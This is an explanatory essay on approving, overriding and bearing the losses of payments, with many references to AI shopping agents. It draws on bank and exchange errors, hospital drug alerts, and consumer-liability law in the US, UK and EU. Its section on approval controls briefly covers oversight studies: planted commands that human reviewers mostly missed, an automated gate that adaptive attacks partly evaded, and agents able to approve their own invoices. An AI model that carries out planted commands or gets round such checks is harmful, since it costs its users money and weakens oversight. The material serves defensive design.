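Citibank, part of the same group, had sent out far more money by mistake in August 2020, even though three people approved the payment. Revlon, the cosmetics company, had borrowed $1.8 billion from lenders in 2016, and Citibank's job was to pass Revlon's payments on to them. Some lenders were now exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay every lender the interest earned so far. The loan wasn't due for another three years.

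In *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, follows the trial judge's findings of fact almost word for word. Citibank meant to send out only the interest on a loan to Revlon, but its loan software, Flexcube, made this awkward. The easiest method was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then direct the outstanding balance of about $894 million to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps money inside the bank.

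Citibank required three people to review such a payment. One employee entered it, a second checked it, and a senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval. By default, Flexcube sent payments to outside parties. The trial judge found that staff had to change three settings to keep the balance inside the bank, as Citibank's manual explained. The judge also found that all three people believed changing one was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not state the amount. It matched what the staff expected, since the interest was supposed to leave.

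Citibank discovered the next day that it had repaid the loan with its own money. Investors considered Revlon deeply insolvent and were trading parts of the loan at 20% to 30% of face value, so the lenders had little financial reason to return the money. Some kept about $500 million. The trial judge ruled for these lenders in 2021, but the Second Circuit overturned the ruling in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that Citibank settled with all ten of these lenders that December, more than two years after the payment.

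### An order for 610,000 shares at one yen

On 8 December 2005, a client of Mizuho Securities, a Japanese broker, wanted to sell one share of J-Com for ¥610,000. J-Com had joined the Tokyo Stock Exchange that day. A Mizuho employee instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at ¥1 each, which was 42 times the number of shares that existed. Senzu (2013), in *証券取引所が取引参加者に対して負う責任*, sets out the timeline from the court's judgment:

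- **9:27:56.** Mizuho's terminal has displayed the warning "Beyond price limit". The employee presses Enter twice to ignore it, and the order goes to the exchange.
- **9:29:21.** Mizuho notices the mistake and tries to cancel, but a fault in the exchange's software prevents the cancellation.
- **9:31:29.** Buyers have now bought more J-Com shares than exist.
- **9:33:25.** Sales reach 43,535 shares, three times the number in existence.
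- **9:35:33.** Mizuho starts buying up its own order, which finally removes it from the market.

Mizuho lost more than ¥41 billion, about $340 million at the time. The court called the order extremely careless because the employee had ignored the warning. It also criticised Mizuho's order controls. The warning was a single short line in plain view, unlike the list at Citigroup.

### Why people continued

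Reading all of Citigroup's warnings would have meant scrolling through another 39 screens, which few people would do for a trade they considered routine. Traders also saw the same pop-up too often. In November 2020, 18 months before the accident, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up warning about price limits and sent the order anyway. The warning was correct, because a software update had wrongly applied clients' price limits to Citigroup's own trades. The loss that day was small. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader indicated that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Dismissing such a frequent warning fits the experiments on habituation.

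The warnings also left out the most important information. Citigroup's pop-up had a warning about the basket's total value at the bottom of its list, but with the data feed down, it showed only that the software couldn't find the value. Mizuho's warning covered a price limit but not the impossible number of shares. Flexcube's warning didn't distinguish between sending out some interest and sending out $894 million.

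Adding the missing figure might not have been enough, though. Citigroup's last confirmation box showed $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, but by then the trader had checked what looked like the right total and dismissed a long list of warnings. The figure might have worked better if it had appeared before those steps, beside the amount of a normal trade.

Continuing was also easier than checking. Citigroup's pop-up had no button to go back and correct an order, so a cautious trader had to cancel the entire basket and start again. At Mizuho, pressing Enter twice was enough to continue. The Agentic Risk Standard gives Andy a similar choice, since he can cancel or proceed but has no option to ask the underwriter what was wrong. He would have to give up the lens to avoid the risk, even if a simple correction could have satisfied the underwriter.

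The Revlon payment failed for a different reason. Its reviewers had learned the same wrong rule about Flexcube. If a checker and a final approver each miss 10% of mistakes independently, only 1% get past both. But if they share a wrong rule, they will both miss every mistake it causes, and adding more people with the same training won't help. Similarly, if a company's purchasing manager and finance manager both rely on an AI agent's summary of a $40,000 purchase, a false statement in that summary can mislead them both.

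Time pressure probably contributed too, although it is harder to link to a particular click. Citigroup's trader was hedging a client's order, so the bank was exposed to price changes until the trade went through. The tool that could have helped build the basket was unavailable, and the trader entered the order within minutes of receiving the client's request. The Revlon team received its instructions at about 4 p.m., and the money for that day's interest payments arrived at 4:54 p.m. Andy would be under similar pressure if an AI agent found a lens at a price that expired that night.

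### How exceptions became normal

Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the COVID pandemic had made markets unusually volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the accident in May 2022. The FCA found that this control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders, worth $2.4 billion, and that the old threshold would have suspended more.

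In another Citigroup system, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum size of a quote about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Thirty-one of those changes were increases. The traders didn't know they needed approval, so they probably didn't think of the changes as overrides. A company that counted only formal overrides would have missed them.

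Citigroup's internal auditors had also reported in August 2020 that, in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, nobody monitored whether traders were right to override warnings in several systems, including the one later involved in the accident. The auditors were looking mainly at other trading desks, but they warned that mistaken orders could get through and disrupt the market, as one did 21 months later.

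Citigroup's monitoring also failed while the mistaken sale was under way. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Software filtered out most of the alerts that another team should have seen. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly.

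A company that uses the Agentic Risk Standard would have a signed record of every override, which could have helped Citigroup's managers. But someone would still have to check the record for patterns, such as an employee who overrides every refusal or a provider whose customers repeatedly have to override refusals.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital researchers count the warnings that doctors were right to dismiss, which bank investigators seldom do for traders. They do so because doctors who prescribe by computer see large numbers of alerts about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Many of these alerts don't apply to the patient, and a doctor who obeyed them all would withhold useful treatment.

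Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. The average override rate ranged from 46% to 96%, and reviewers later judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. If doctors override 900 of every 1,000 alerts, then anywhere from none to about 640 of those overrides could be mistakes. A high override rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it could mean that the doctors are careless or that the alerts are bad.

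Doctors most often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Andy might give a similar reason if he had bought from the same dealer twice without trouble. His reason could be just as sound, but two good purchases are limited evidence about a third. Unlike the doctors, he also can't release the $900 and then monitor it for early signs of trouble.

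Judging overrides afterwards takes expertise, and it would be harder for payments because one that loses money wasn't necessarily a mistake. A purchase with a 5% risk will sometimes fail. Reviewers would have to judge the decision by what Andy could have known when he signed. They would also need the underwriter's reasons for refusing, which the standard doesn't require anyone to record.

### When nobody can override

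Removing the option to override can also cause harm, since many overrides are right. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert that doctors could not easily get past. It appeared when they prescribed the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with about 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed a drug that four patients needed.

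The alert was far more effective than an ordinary warning, but it did enough harm to end the trial. Payments rarely involve that kind of danger, and Andy doesn't urgently need a lens. A refusal could matter much more if an agent were paying for an urgent repair or a flight home and nobody was available to correct a mistaken risk estimate.

In the J-Com order, people were unable to stop an automated system. Staff at the exchange began to notice something unusual at 9:28 and soon realised that the order was probably a mistake. They phoned Mizuho at 9:29:46 but reached an employee who hadn't placed it. The monitoring staff couldn't halt trading themselves. According to SOFTIC's *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), they had to contact another group, wait for its decision and then receive an instruction to act. By the time that group decided to halt trading, Mizuho had bought up the rest of its order.

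The Tokyo Stock Exchange at first blamed Mizuho for entering the cancellation incorrectly. In *Concerning The Stock/Convertible Bond Trading System Irregularity* (2005), it withdrew that explanation and admitted that its own software was at fault. The software had changed the ¥1 price to ¥572,000, the lowest price allowed that day, and could not cancel an order repriced this way while buyers' orders were still matching it.

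Mizuho noticed its mistake within 90 seconds, and most of the damage came afterwards. This case supports giving people a reliable way to stop a payment, and suggests that a working cancel button can matter more than a better warning.

In 2009, the Tokyo District Court ruled that the Tokyo Stock Exchange should have halted trading by 9:35. It held the exchange responsible for 70% of the losses from trades after that time and Mizuho for the other 30%. Tokyo Stock Exchange Group's *訴訟の判決について* (2009) gives the award as ¥10.7 billion plus interest, about a quarter of what Mizuho had claimed. The law professor 弥永 reports in *システム開発・運用と重過失* (2013) that the Tokyo High Court largely upheld the decision. Senzu thinks Mizuho got off too lightly, and compares it to a homeowner who starts a fire through gross carelessness and then complains that the firefighters were slow.

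Mizuho couldn't recover its losses from the earlier trades because it had accepted the exchange's rules, which excused the exchange from paying for ordinary mistakes. Those rules didn't excuse gross negligence, and the District Court decided that failing to halt trading by 9:35 was grossly negligent.

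## Who pays after an approved payment goes wrong

The J-Com order led to years of litigation over how two companies should split a loss. For consumer payments, lawmakers have mostly decided the split in advance, usually based on whether the consumer authorised the payment rather than on who was careless.

Suppose Andy is going to a wedding near Chicago. He signs a mandate that lets an agent book a hotel in the Chicago area for four nights, at up to $2,000. The agent books a non-refundable room for exactly $2,000, but it is 40 miles from the wedding. The hotel is honest and has the room ready. In a second version, an underwriter first declines to cover the booking, and Andy signs an acknowledgement that he bears the full risk.

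Under the Agentic Risk Standard alone, Andy could lose the $2,000 in either version, even with cover. An underwriter repays only the kinds of failure named in its policy, and a booking that matches the signed agreement may not be one of them. He could then recover money only through payment law, the card networks' rules or a claim against the agent's provider.

### Debit cards in the United States

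Regulation E limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers from personal accounts, including debit card payments. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another person starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the card or code, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer use it. If a relative or co-worker with permission to use the card spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable.

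Andy's agent stayed within its mandate, so it had authority and he bears the whole $2,000. He would probably bear it even if the agent had ignored a $1,500 limit, because the agent would then resemble the overspending relative.

Lawyers disagree about how far that comparison goes. Goodwin considers the matter largely settled, because users are generally responsible for payments made by anyone or anything they gave their credentials to, including an AI agent. Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, call it unresolved. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E.

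Goodwin's reading seems more likely for an agent that Andy chose and connected himself. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. If the agent is only a tool, Andy started the transfer himself, and if the company behind it counts as the person, Andy gave that company access, so the transfer is authorised in both cases. His position would be stronger if a criminal had taken over the agent, because the regulation treats a transfer as unauthorised when someone obtained the card or code by fraud.

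The classification greatly affects how much Andy owes. For an unauthorised transfer with a stolen card, he would owe at most $50 if he told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if he took longer. If he didn't report a transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, his liability would be unlimited, but only for transfers made after those 60 days. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, carelessness can't raise these limits, even if he wrote his PIN on the card.

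### Credit cards in the United States

Credit cards fall under the Truth in Lending Act, which has a broad test for authorisation. A payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. But Andy has one more argument, because a cardholder can also dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

The table gives Andy's likely loss if he reports any theft promptly.

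| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The booking fits the mandate but not the wedding | $2,000 | $2,000, unless the hotel fails to deliver |
| The agent ignores a $1,500 limit | Probably $2,000 | $2,000 if it had apparent authority, otherwise at most $50 |
| A thief steals the card and books a room | At most $50 | At most $50 |

The hotel has delivered the room it sold, so Andy's dispute should fail. Goodwin expects some cardholders to dispute such payments anyway, presenting dissatisfaction with an agent's choice as a delivery problem. If a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually pays. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the card issuer reimburses the customer first, then can pass the loss to the merchant's bank, and through it to the merchant, unless the merchant can prove that the customer authorised the payment. Large merchants can make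 the agent's provider take this risk by contract, but Goodwin notes that small ones rarely have the bargaining power to do so. A small hotel could therefore bear the loss from a booking that an agent made without knowing about a wedding.

### Whether Andy can sign his rights away

Andy can't sign away his rights for debit cards and other transfers under Regulation E. The U.S. Code's *Waiver of rights* (2024) bars any agreement between a consumer and "any other person" from waiving rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind the regulation. The ban therefore applies to wallet and agent providers as well as banks. Consumers can give up these rights only to settle an existing dispute. If a thief emptied Andy's account, a form accepting "the full risk" would not increase his liability.

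The acknowledgement waives none of Andy's rights, but it can still hurt him, because the strongest rights protect only against unauthorised transfers and his signature is evidence that he authorised this one. If the agent had exceeded its $1,500 limit without an override, Andy could at least argue that he never agreed to a $2,000 room. Once he signs an override, the provider holds a message tied to that exact booking and price, which helps to prove that he has no right to a refund.

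The signature probably matters most in a claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin thinks existing law doesn't resolve these claims, so courts will decide them case by case from what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Andy could argue that his instruction implicitly required a room near the wedding. The provider would reply that he accepted the full risk. He could answer that he accepted the risk that the agent would fail to do the job, not the risk that it would do the wrong job. That seems reasonable, but no court appears to have ruled on it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts have yet to apply the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

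Banks are also changing their contracts. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo may treat requests made through a customer's third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. This clause can't increase the customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer either, but it helps the bank argue that the transfer was authorised.

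All these protections depend on the payment method. Klungness and colleagues note that Regulation E's protections have not been extended to payments made directly in cryptocurrency. If Andy overrides a refusal and pays that way, his acknowledgement might be the main document about who bears the loss.

### What the card networks and American regulators have said

Visa has the most explicit rule. FBT Gibbons' *The payment infrastructure layer* reports that Visa's public rulebook has included provisions on agents since April 2026. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) summarises the 24 October edition as making the cardholder responsible for anything the agent's provider does. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes the rule as applying "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" and lists an acknowledgement of this responsibility among Visa's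 requirements. If that is right, every Visa customer who uses an agent accepts a milder version of what Andy signs, even when no payment has been refused.

Visa also requires the agent's provider to verify the cardholder's identity, obtain consent, give each instruction an expiry date and buy only within the cardholder's criteria. The provider must keep the order confirmation available for at least 120 days, and Visa can disqualify a provider. The wedding booking breaks none of these rules. If the agent had ignored a price limit, its provider would have broken Visa's rules, but Andy would still be responsible for the purchase under those rules, which create no separate dispute procedure for agents.

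Mastercard's published guidance requires clear user intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but Chargeflow found nothing in it on who is liable. Chargeflow sells card-dispute software, so it has an interest in telling merchants that the rules are unsettled. However, law firms describe similar gaps.

American officials have mostly pointed to existing law. Chargeflow reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, and warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. That month, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller named liability as one of the open problems. In November, according to PYMNTS, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings*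 (2026) reports that the payments company FIS instead told lawmakers at a hearing on 2 December to look to existing payment rules, which would often leave the loss with the user.

### Britain's refunds for authorised payments

Under British law, too, liability depends first on whether the payment was authorised. A payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way agreed with the payment company, even if someone else started it for them. If Andy lived in Britain and the room cost £2,000, he would still bear the loss, with or without an acknowledgement.

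But Britain also protects many people whom a criminal has tricked into authorising a payment (authorised push payment fraud). Since October 2024, the victim's bank has had to refund most such transfers between British accounts. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) explains that the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to a cap of £85,000. If Andy had paid by bank transfer for a hotel that didn't exist, his bank would refund the £2,000, less an optional excess of up to £100. The criminal's bank would then contribute half of the refund.

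A bank can reject a claim if the customer failed the scheme's standard of caution through gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. The standard requires customers to consider specific warnings from their bank or the authorities, report the fraud promptly, answer the bank's reasonable questions and agree to a police report. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and it can't use this exception against a customer whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves from the fraud.

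A customer who ignores a warning therefore doesn't automatically lose the claim. To count against the customer, the warning has to concern the particular payment and make clear how likely the bank thinks fraud is, so a standard notice shown before every transfer is weak evidence. Andy's acknowledgement would also be weak evidence, since the Agentic Risk Standard doesn't require anyone to give him a reason for the refusal or an estimate of the risk. If his wallet had shown him that a third of similar jobs fail, he might not have signed, and if he had, it would be fairer to hold the signature against him.

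The British rules were not written for agents, so it is unclear, for example, whether a victim can claim if the criminal deceived the agent and the victim never saw the message. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat fraud involving agents in a similar way, which could expose banks to large losses because agents can authorise payments quickly. HM Treasury asked in *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, whether the rules on consent and on liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. Chargeflow found no published response by mid-November.

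### The European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which still applies in late 2026, users bear the cost of payments they authorised, as in Britain, so Andy would lose the €2,000. A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the directive after a transition period. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The regulation would require payment companies to refund customers deceived by a criminal posing as their own payment company, if the customers report the fraud and were not grossly negligent. Payment companies would also be liable for losses if they lacked proper fraud prevention. Neither rule would help Andy, because his payment went to an honest hotel that was in the wrong place.

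The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, includes rules for shopping agents. According to Chargeflow, consumers would choose whether an agent must get their confirmation for every contract, only for contracts that meet criteria they set, or for none. If the agent's provider had a conflict of interest, such as a commission from a hotel, it would have to disclose the conflict and get the consumer's confirmation regardless of the setting. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

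Under the proposal, using an agent would not waive any consumer rights, even with no confirmation. This would stop a form from removing Andy's rights, but it wouldn't give him new ones. EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but not from accommodation booked for specific dates. The proposal doesn't cover financial services, and Parliament and the Council may change it.

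### Who has a reason to prevent the loss

Making someone pay for failures encourages care only if that person can see the risk and reduce it. How the loss is split can matter a lot. In an invented example, an agent gets 10% of its $2,000 bookings wrong, and an extra check, costing the provider $20 per booking, would cut this to 4%. The check would prevent an average loss of $120 per booking, so it is worth having.

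If Andy bears the loss and the provider risks only a $50 fee, the check saves the provider $3 per booking, so the provider has little reason to add it. If the provider bears half of the $2,000 loss, the check saves it $60 per booking, ignoring the fee. In this example, the check pays for itself once the provider bears a sixth of the loss.

Andy can sometimes prevent losses too. Suppose that reading the confirmation screen costs him $5 worth of time and catches half of the remaining errors, cutting the failure rate from 4% to 2%. That saves $40 on average. With a full refund, reading only saves him the trouble of making a claim. With a $100 excess like the British one, it also saves him $2 on average, which is less than the $5 it costs him. If he bears half the loss, it saves him $20, so he has a good reason to read.

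This argument for sharing the loss fails if the screen doesn't show where the hotel is, because reading the screen wouldn't reveal the mistake. Andy could only use the agent less, and he would lose good bookings along with bad ones. The same is true when someone overrides a refusal that came with no explanation. Bearing the full risk might lead Andy to cancel more often, but it can't help him choose which jobs to cancel.

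Competition could push providers to reduce failures only if someone first collected and published each agent's failure rate, because a family that books two holidays a year would take decades to learn whether an agent fails 4% or 10% of the time. Defenders of the acknowledgement could argue that customers who could compare those rates would pay up to $120 more for the agent with the extra check, so no one would need to make its provider liable.

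Merchants are often a poor choice to bear the loss. The hotel could not have known about the wedding, so after losing a dispute it can prevent the next one only by refusing agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants to block agents' purchases with their existing fraud controls. A card network is better placed to bear the loss because it can decide which agents to admit. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express's promise to cover erroneous purchases applies to registered agents, which gives the company a reason to be selective about which agents it registers.

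American licensing law could discourage providers from building the controls that would let them stop a bad payment. Klungness and colleagues warn that a platform that can override, pause or redirect payments may face closer scrutiny as a money transmitter and may need state licences.

### What the British refunds have done so far

The British scheme is the closest thing to a real test of whether refunds make people careless. In its first months, victims got back nearly 90% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the scheme. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted about 8% fewer cases of authorised push payment fraud in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, before the scheme began, but total losses rose by about 12%.

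The fall in the number of cases is mildly reassuring, because cases would be expected to rise if refunds had made customers much more careless. But banks also had a new reason to stop fraud, and better controls could have hidden some extra carelessness. Losses rose, so the average case became larger, which might reflect less caution with large sums or a shift by criminals towards investment scams. These totals aren't enough to distinguish between the explanations. A better test would compare how customers with different levels of cover respond to the same warning.

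The evidence also doesn't transfer easily to Andy's override. A fraud victim usually doesn't know that a criminal is involved, so the promise of a refund can do little to affect their decision. Andy knows that an underwriter has refused his job. If he could sign and still get a full refund, he would have every reason to go ahead, and the underwriter's refusal would no longer limit anyone's losses. Fully refunding every override would probably make people less careful, and by more than refunding fraud victims does. Making the provider share the loss of principal would have a smaller effect, because Andy would still have money at stake.

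### When an employee signs for the company

Now suppose Andy's employer is paying for the room, and he signs as an employee. The company has fewer protections than he would have as a consumer, because Regulation E covers only accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Commercial payment orders and all wire transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a cryptographic key. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it.

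If the agent used the company's key correctly, the company bears the $2,000 loss under the account agreement it signed, perhaps years earlier. Andy's acknowledgement adds almost nothing to the bank's position.

The loss usually stays with the company because the money was the company's and Andy was acting on its behalf. Citigroup, for example, took the $48 million trading loss itself. Andy's employer could try to recover the money from him, but many places restrict deductions from wages, and few employees could repay a large sum. For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act lets a business with at least ten employee cards agree to give up the $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use, but neither the business nor the card issuer can make an employee pay more than that limit.

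Andy is the easiest person for investigators to blame because his name is on the acknowledgement. He could lose a bonus or his job over a decision he made with poor information, while the manager who chose the agent and set the approval rules did not have to sign an acknowledgement.

This doesn't necessarily make him careful in the right way. If he refuses a good booking, his colleagues complain that day, but if he approves a bad one, no one may ever find out. An employee who cares about his reputation might approve whatever his boss seems to want and refuse anything unusual, without looking closely at either.

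A manager who can change the approval screen, the spending limits or the choice of agent has far more power to prevent another bad booking than the employee who clicks "proceed". British financial regulation offers one way to hold such managers responsible. Freshfields explains that senior managers at regulated firms must understand and reduce the risks in their areas, including risks from AI that the firm neither built nor licensed. A parliamentary committee has asked the FCA for guidance on what this means when AI causes harm, and HM Treasury is considering stronger accountability for senior managers at payment companies.

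## Controls that make an override safer and what they cost

A manager who sets approval rules has to weigh the bad payments they let through against the good ones they block. The table assumes that a company's AI agents make 1,000 payment requests, 20 of them bad, and that the company loses $5,000 on each bad one it approves. It applies the approval rates from the four-interface study by Hossain and colleagues and adds two controls that work without a person.

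| Control | Bad requests approved | Money lost | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $100,000 | 0 |
| Person with a conventional prompt | 11 | $55,000 | about 82 |
| Person with the best screen | about 5 | about $24,000 | about 139 |
| Automatic gate | about 1 | about $6,000 | about 57 |
| $500 hard limit | up to 20 | at most $10,000 | all those above $500 |

The best screen saves about $31,000 compared with the conventional prompt, but it leads to about 57 more refusals of good requests. It is therefore worth having if a wrongly refused payment costs the company less than about $540 on average. Such a refusal will often cost less than that, because the employee can explain the purchase and ask again, but one that stops a production line could cost far more. Reviewers also take about twice as long with the best screen, which adds nearly five hours over 1,000 requests.

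The automatic gate is the software behind that screen. It tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks any action that would break the user's written restriction, or for which there is too little evidence to tell. Hossain and colleagues tested it on 120 scripted violations and 120 harmless requests. The gate let through 7 violations and blocked 7 harmless requests.

A gate for payments would probably do worse. It can enforce a written rule about who may receive money, but it can't identify a dealer who satisfies every rule but will never ship the lens. It also depends on a complete record of the agent's actions. The share of harmless tasks that agents finished fell to 77% when parts of the record were missing. When the researchers adapted their attacks to the gate, it caught 60 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, down from 69.

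The $500 limit caps the loss at 20 payments of $500, but it also blocks every larger payment, including legitimate ones. It would rarely affect a company that mostly buys printer paper, but a company that buys $40,000 parts couldn't use it.

The figures for human reviewers are probably too optimistic, because half the requests in the study were bad, compared with only one in 50 here. People who rarely find a target often miss it when it appears. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes this problem in airport baggage checks and in breast cancer screening, where three to five of every 1,000 cases are cancers. Similarly, an approver who has just approved 49 good requests has learned that approving is nearly always right. If reviewers missed 86% of the bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, the company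 would lose about $86,000.

### Stating the loss and the reason

A warning such as "If this fails, you lose all $900" helps meet the test of whether the person understood the risk. The FCA's trials are fairly good evidence that plain warnings improve understanding, though the warnings change decisions less. But every $900 purchase carries the same warning, so to tell bad payments from good ones, Andy also needs to know why the payment was refused.

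The reason has to be specific enough to check. If he is told that "the dealer changed its bank account last week," he can phone the dealer, but "high risk" gives him nothing to check. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking each claim on an approval screen to the recorded events behind it and marking where evidence is missing. They cite an earlier study in which a new layout helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also gave them false confidence.

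*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action. It recommends also showing them the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. Anthropic's results suggest some caution about showing the reasoning, since its automated reviewer did worse when it could see the agent's messages. People may react differently, but the reason for a refusal should come from the underwriter, not the agent that proposed the purchase.

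Explanations have a drawback too, because a dishonest provider can learn from them how to pass the next check. An underwriter could limit this by naming the problem, such as a new bank account, without revealing how it detects such problems.

### A second approver

A second approver is someone other than the requester who must also agree before money moves. Requiring one helps meet two of the tests. Someone with the proper authority is more likely to have signed, and the company gets another chance to catch a bad payment. The control helps more when the requester and the approver make different mistakes.

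One person with the conventional prompt approves 11 of the 20 bad requests. If a second person made mistakes independently, both would approve only about 6, and the loss would fall from $55,000 to about $30,000. But two people looking at the same screen aren't independent, because some bad requests would look fine to anyone who saw it. Suppose 9 of the 20 look fine to everyone, and each person independently approves 2 of the other 11. Both would still approve just over 9 on average, for a loss of about $47,000.

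The second person will also refuse some good requests by mistake. If those mistakes are independent of the first person's, the number of good requests refused rises from about 82 to about 157. The company would save $8,000 but refuse 75 more good payments, so adding the second person is worthwhile only if each of those refusals costs the company less than about $110.

Knowing about the other person can also change how hard people look. Cymek had people search simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or in teams of two who inspected the images one after the other. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, Cymek found no sign that either inspector made less effort. The teams found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. When the marks were visible, second inspectors searched for significantly less time. These teams still found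 more targets than people working alone, so a second approver can still be useful even when they check less carefully.

Hospitals have more practical experience with this control, and their results are less encouraging. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which wards made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses checking and 2.98 with one. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that this reduction of about 29% mattered clinically. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found that there is still not enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. In the observational studies they describe, the share of doses that nurses checked as required ranged from about half to nearly all.

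A second signature doesn't prove that a second check happened. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, two nurses had to sign for each medicine, and the observers called the checks "performative at best". One nurse asked why a dose that was right on Wednesday needed the whole process again. Zhao and colleagues recommend defining what an independent check is, requiring it only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do it.

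The second approver of a payment should decide before seeing the first approver's decision and should use different evidence. One could compare the request with the original instruction while the other phones the supplier, using a number from the company's own records. Companies can also lose the benefit of a second check by giving one agent too many roles. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about agents that can create suppliers, approve their invoices and release the money.

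Andy has no colleague to ask when he buys the lens. He could name a relative as second approver, but then the relative could veto how he spends his own money, which defenders of free choice would dislike.

### Hard limits and the European trading rule

A hard limit mainly helps meet the test about who bears the loss, because it keeps the loss to an amount the payer can afford. It separates good payments from bad ones only by amount, so payers need some way to make a large good payment. European rules for algorithmic trading, in which software places orders, offer a model for allowing exceptions.

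Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, part of *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires trading firms to cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must shut off until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm may still submit an order that these controls have blocked, but only through a procedure with several restrictions:

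- It applies to one specific trade.
- It is temporary and for exceptional circumstances.
- The firm's risk management function verifies it.
- A designated individual at the firm authorises it.

The only restriction on Andy's override is that it applies to a specific job. He can use it in ordinary circumstances and as often as he likes, and he authorises it himself without anyone verifying it.

The article doesn't define exceptional circumstances, and its grammar leaves some doubt about whether the risk staff must verify each override or only the procedure for overrides. For payments, verifying each override would be much safer, since a sound procedure can still release a bad payment. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU, and Citigroup's accident happened in London in 2022, so adopting such a rule doesn't guarantee that a firm's limits work.

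ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published more detailed guidance in February. It distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader may override. Traders should not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first thoroughly reviews the limit behind it. Risk and compliance staff must take part in any change to that limit. In effect, this moves the decision from the person who wants the trade to people who don't benefit from it. The head of a trading desk doesn't count as independent of the desk's traders.

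ESMA recommends that traders overriding a soft block do more than click, for example by re-entering the order's details. At Citigroup, the trader would presumably have typed $58 million, and software could have compared that with the $444 billion order. Andy could likewise type the amount he expects to lose if the job fails.

Exchanges also set their own limits. Under the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, a trading firm has to ask the exchange to accept an order above those limits, again temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. An unusually large order may therefore need approval from two organisations.

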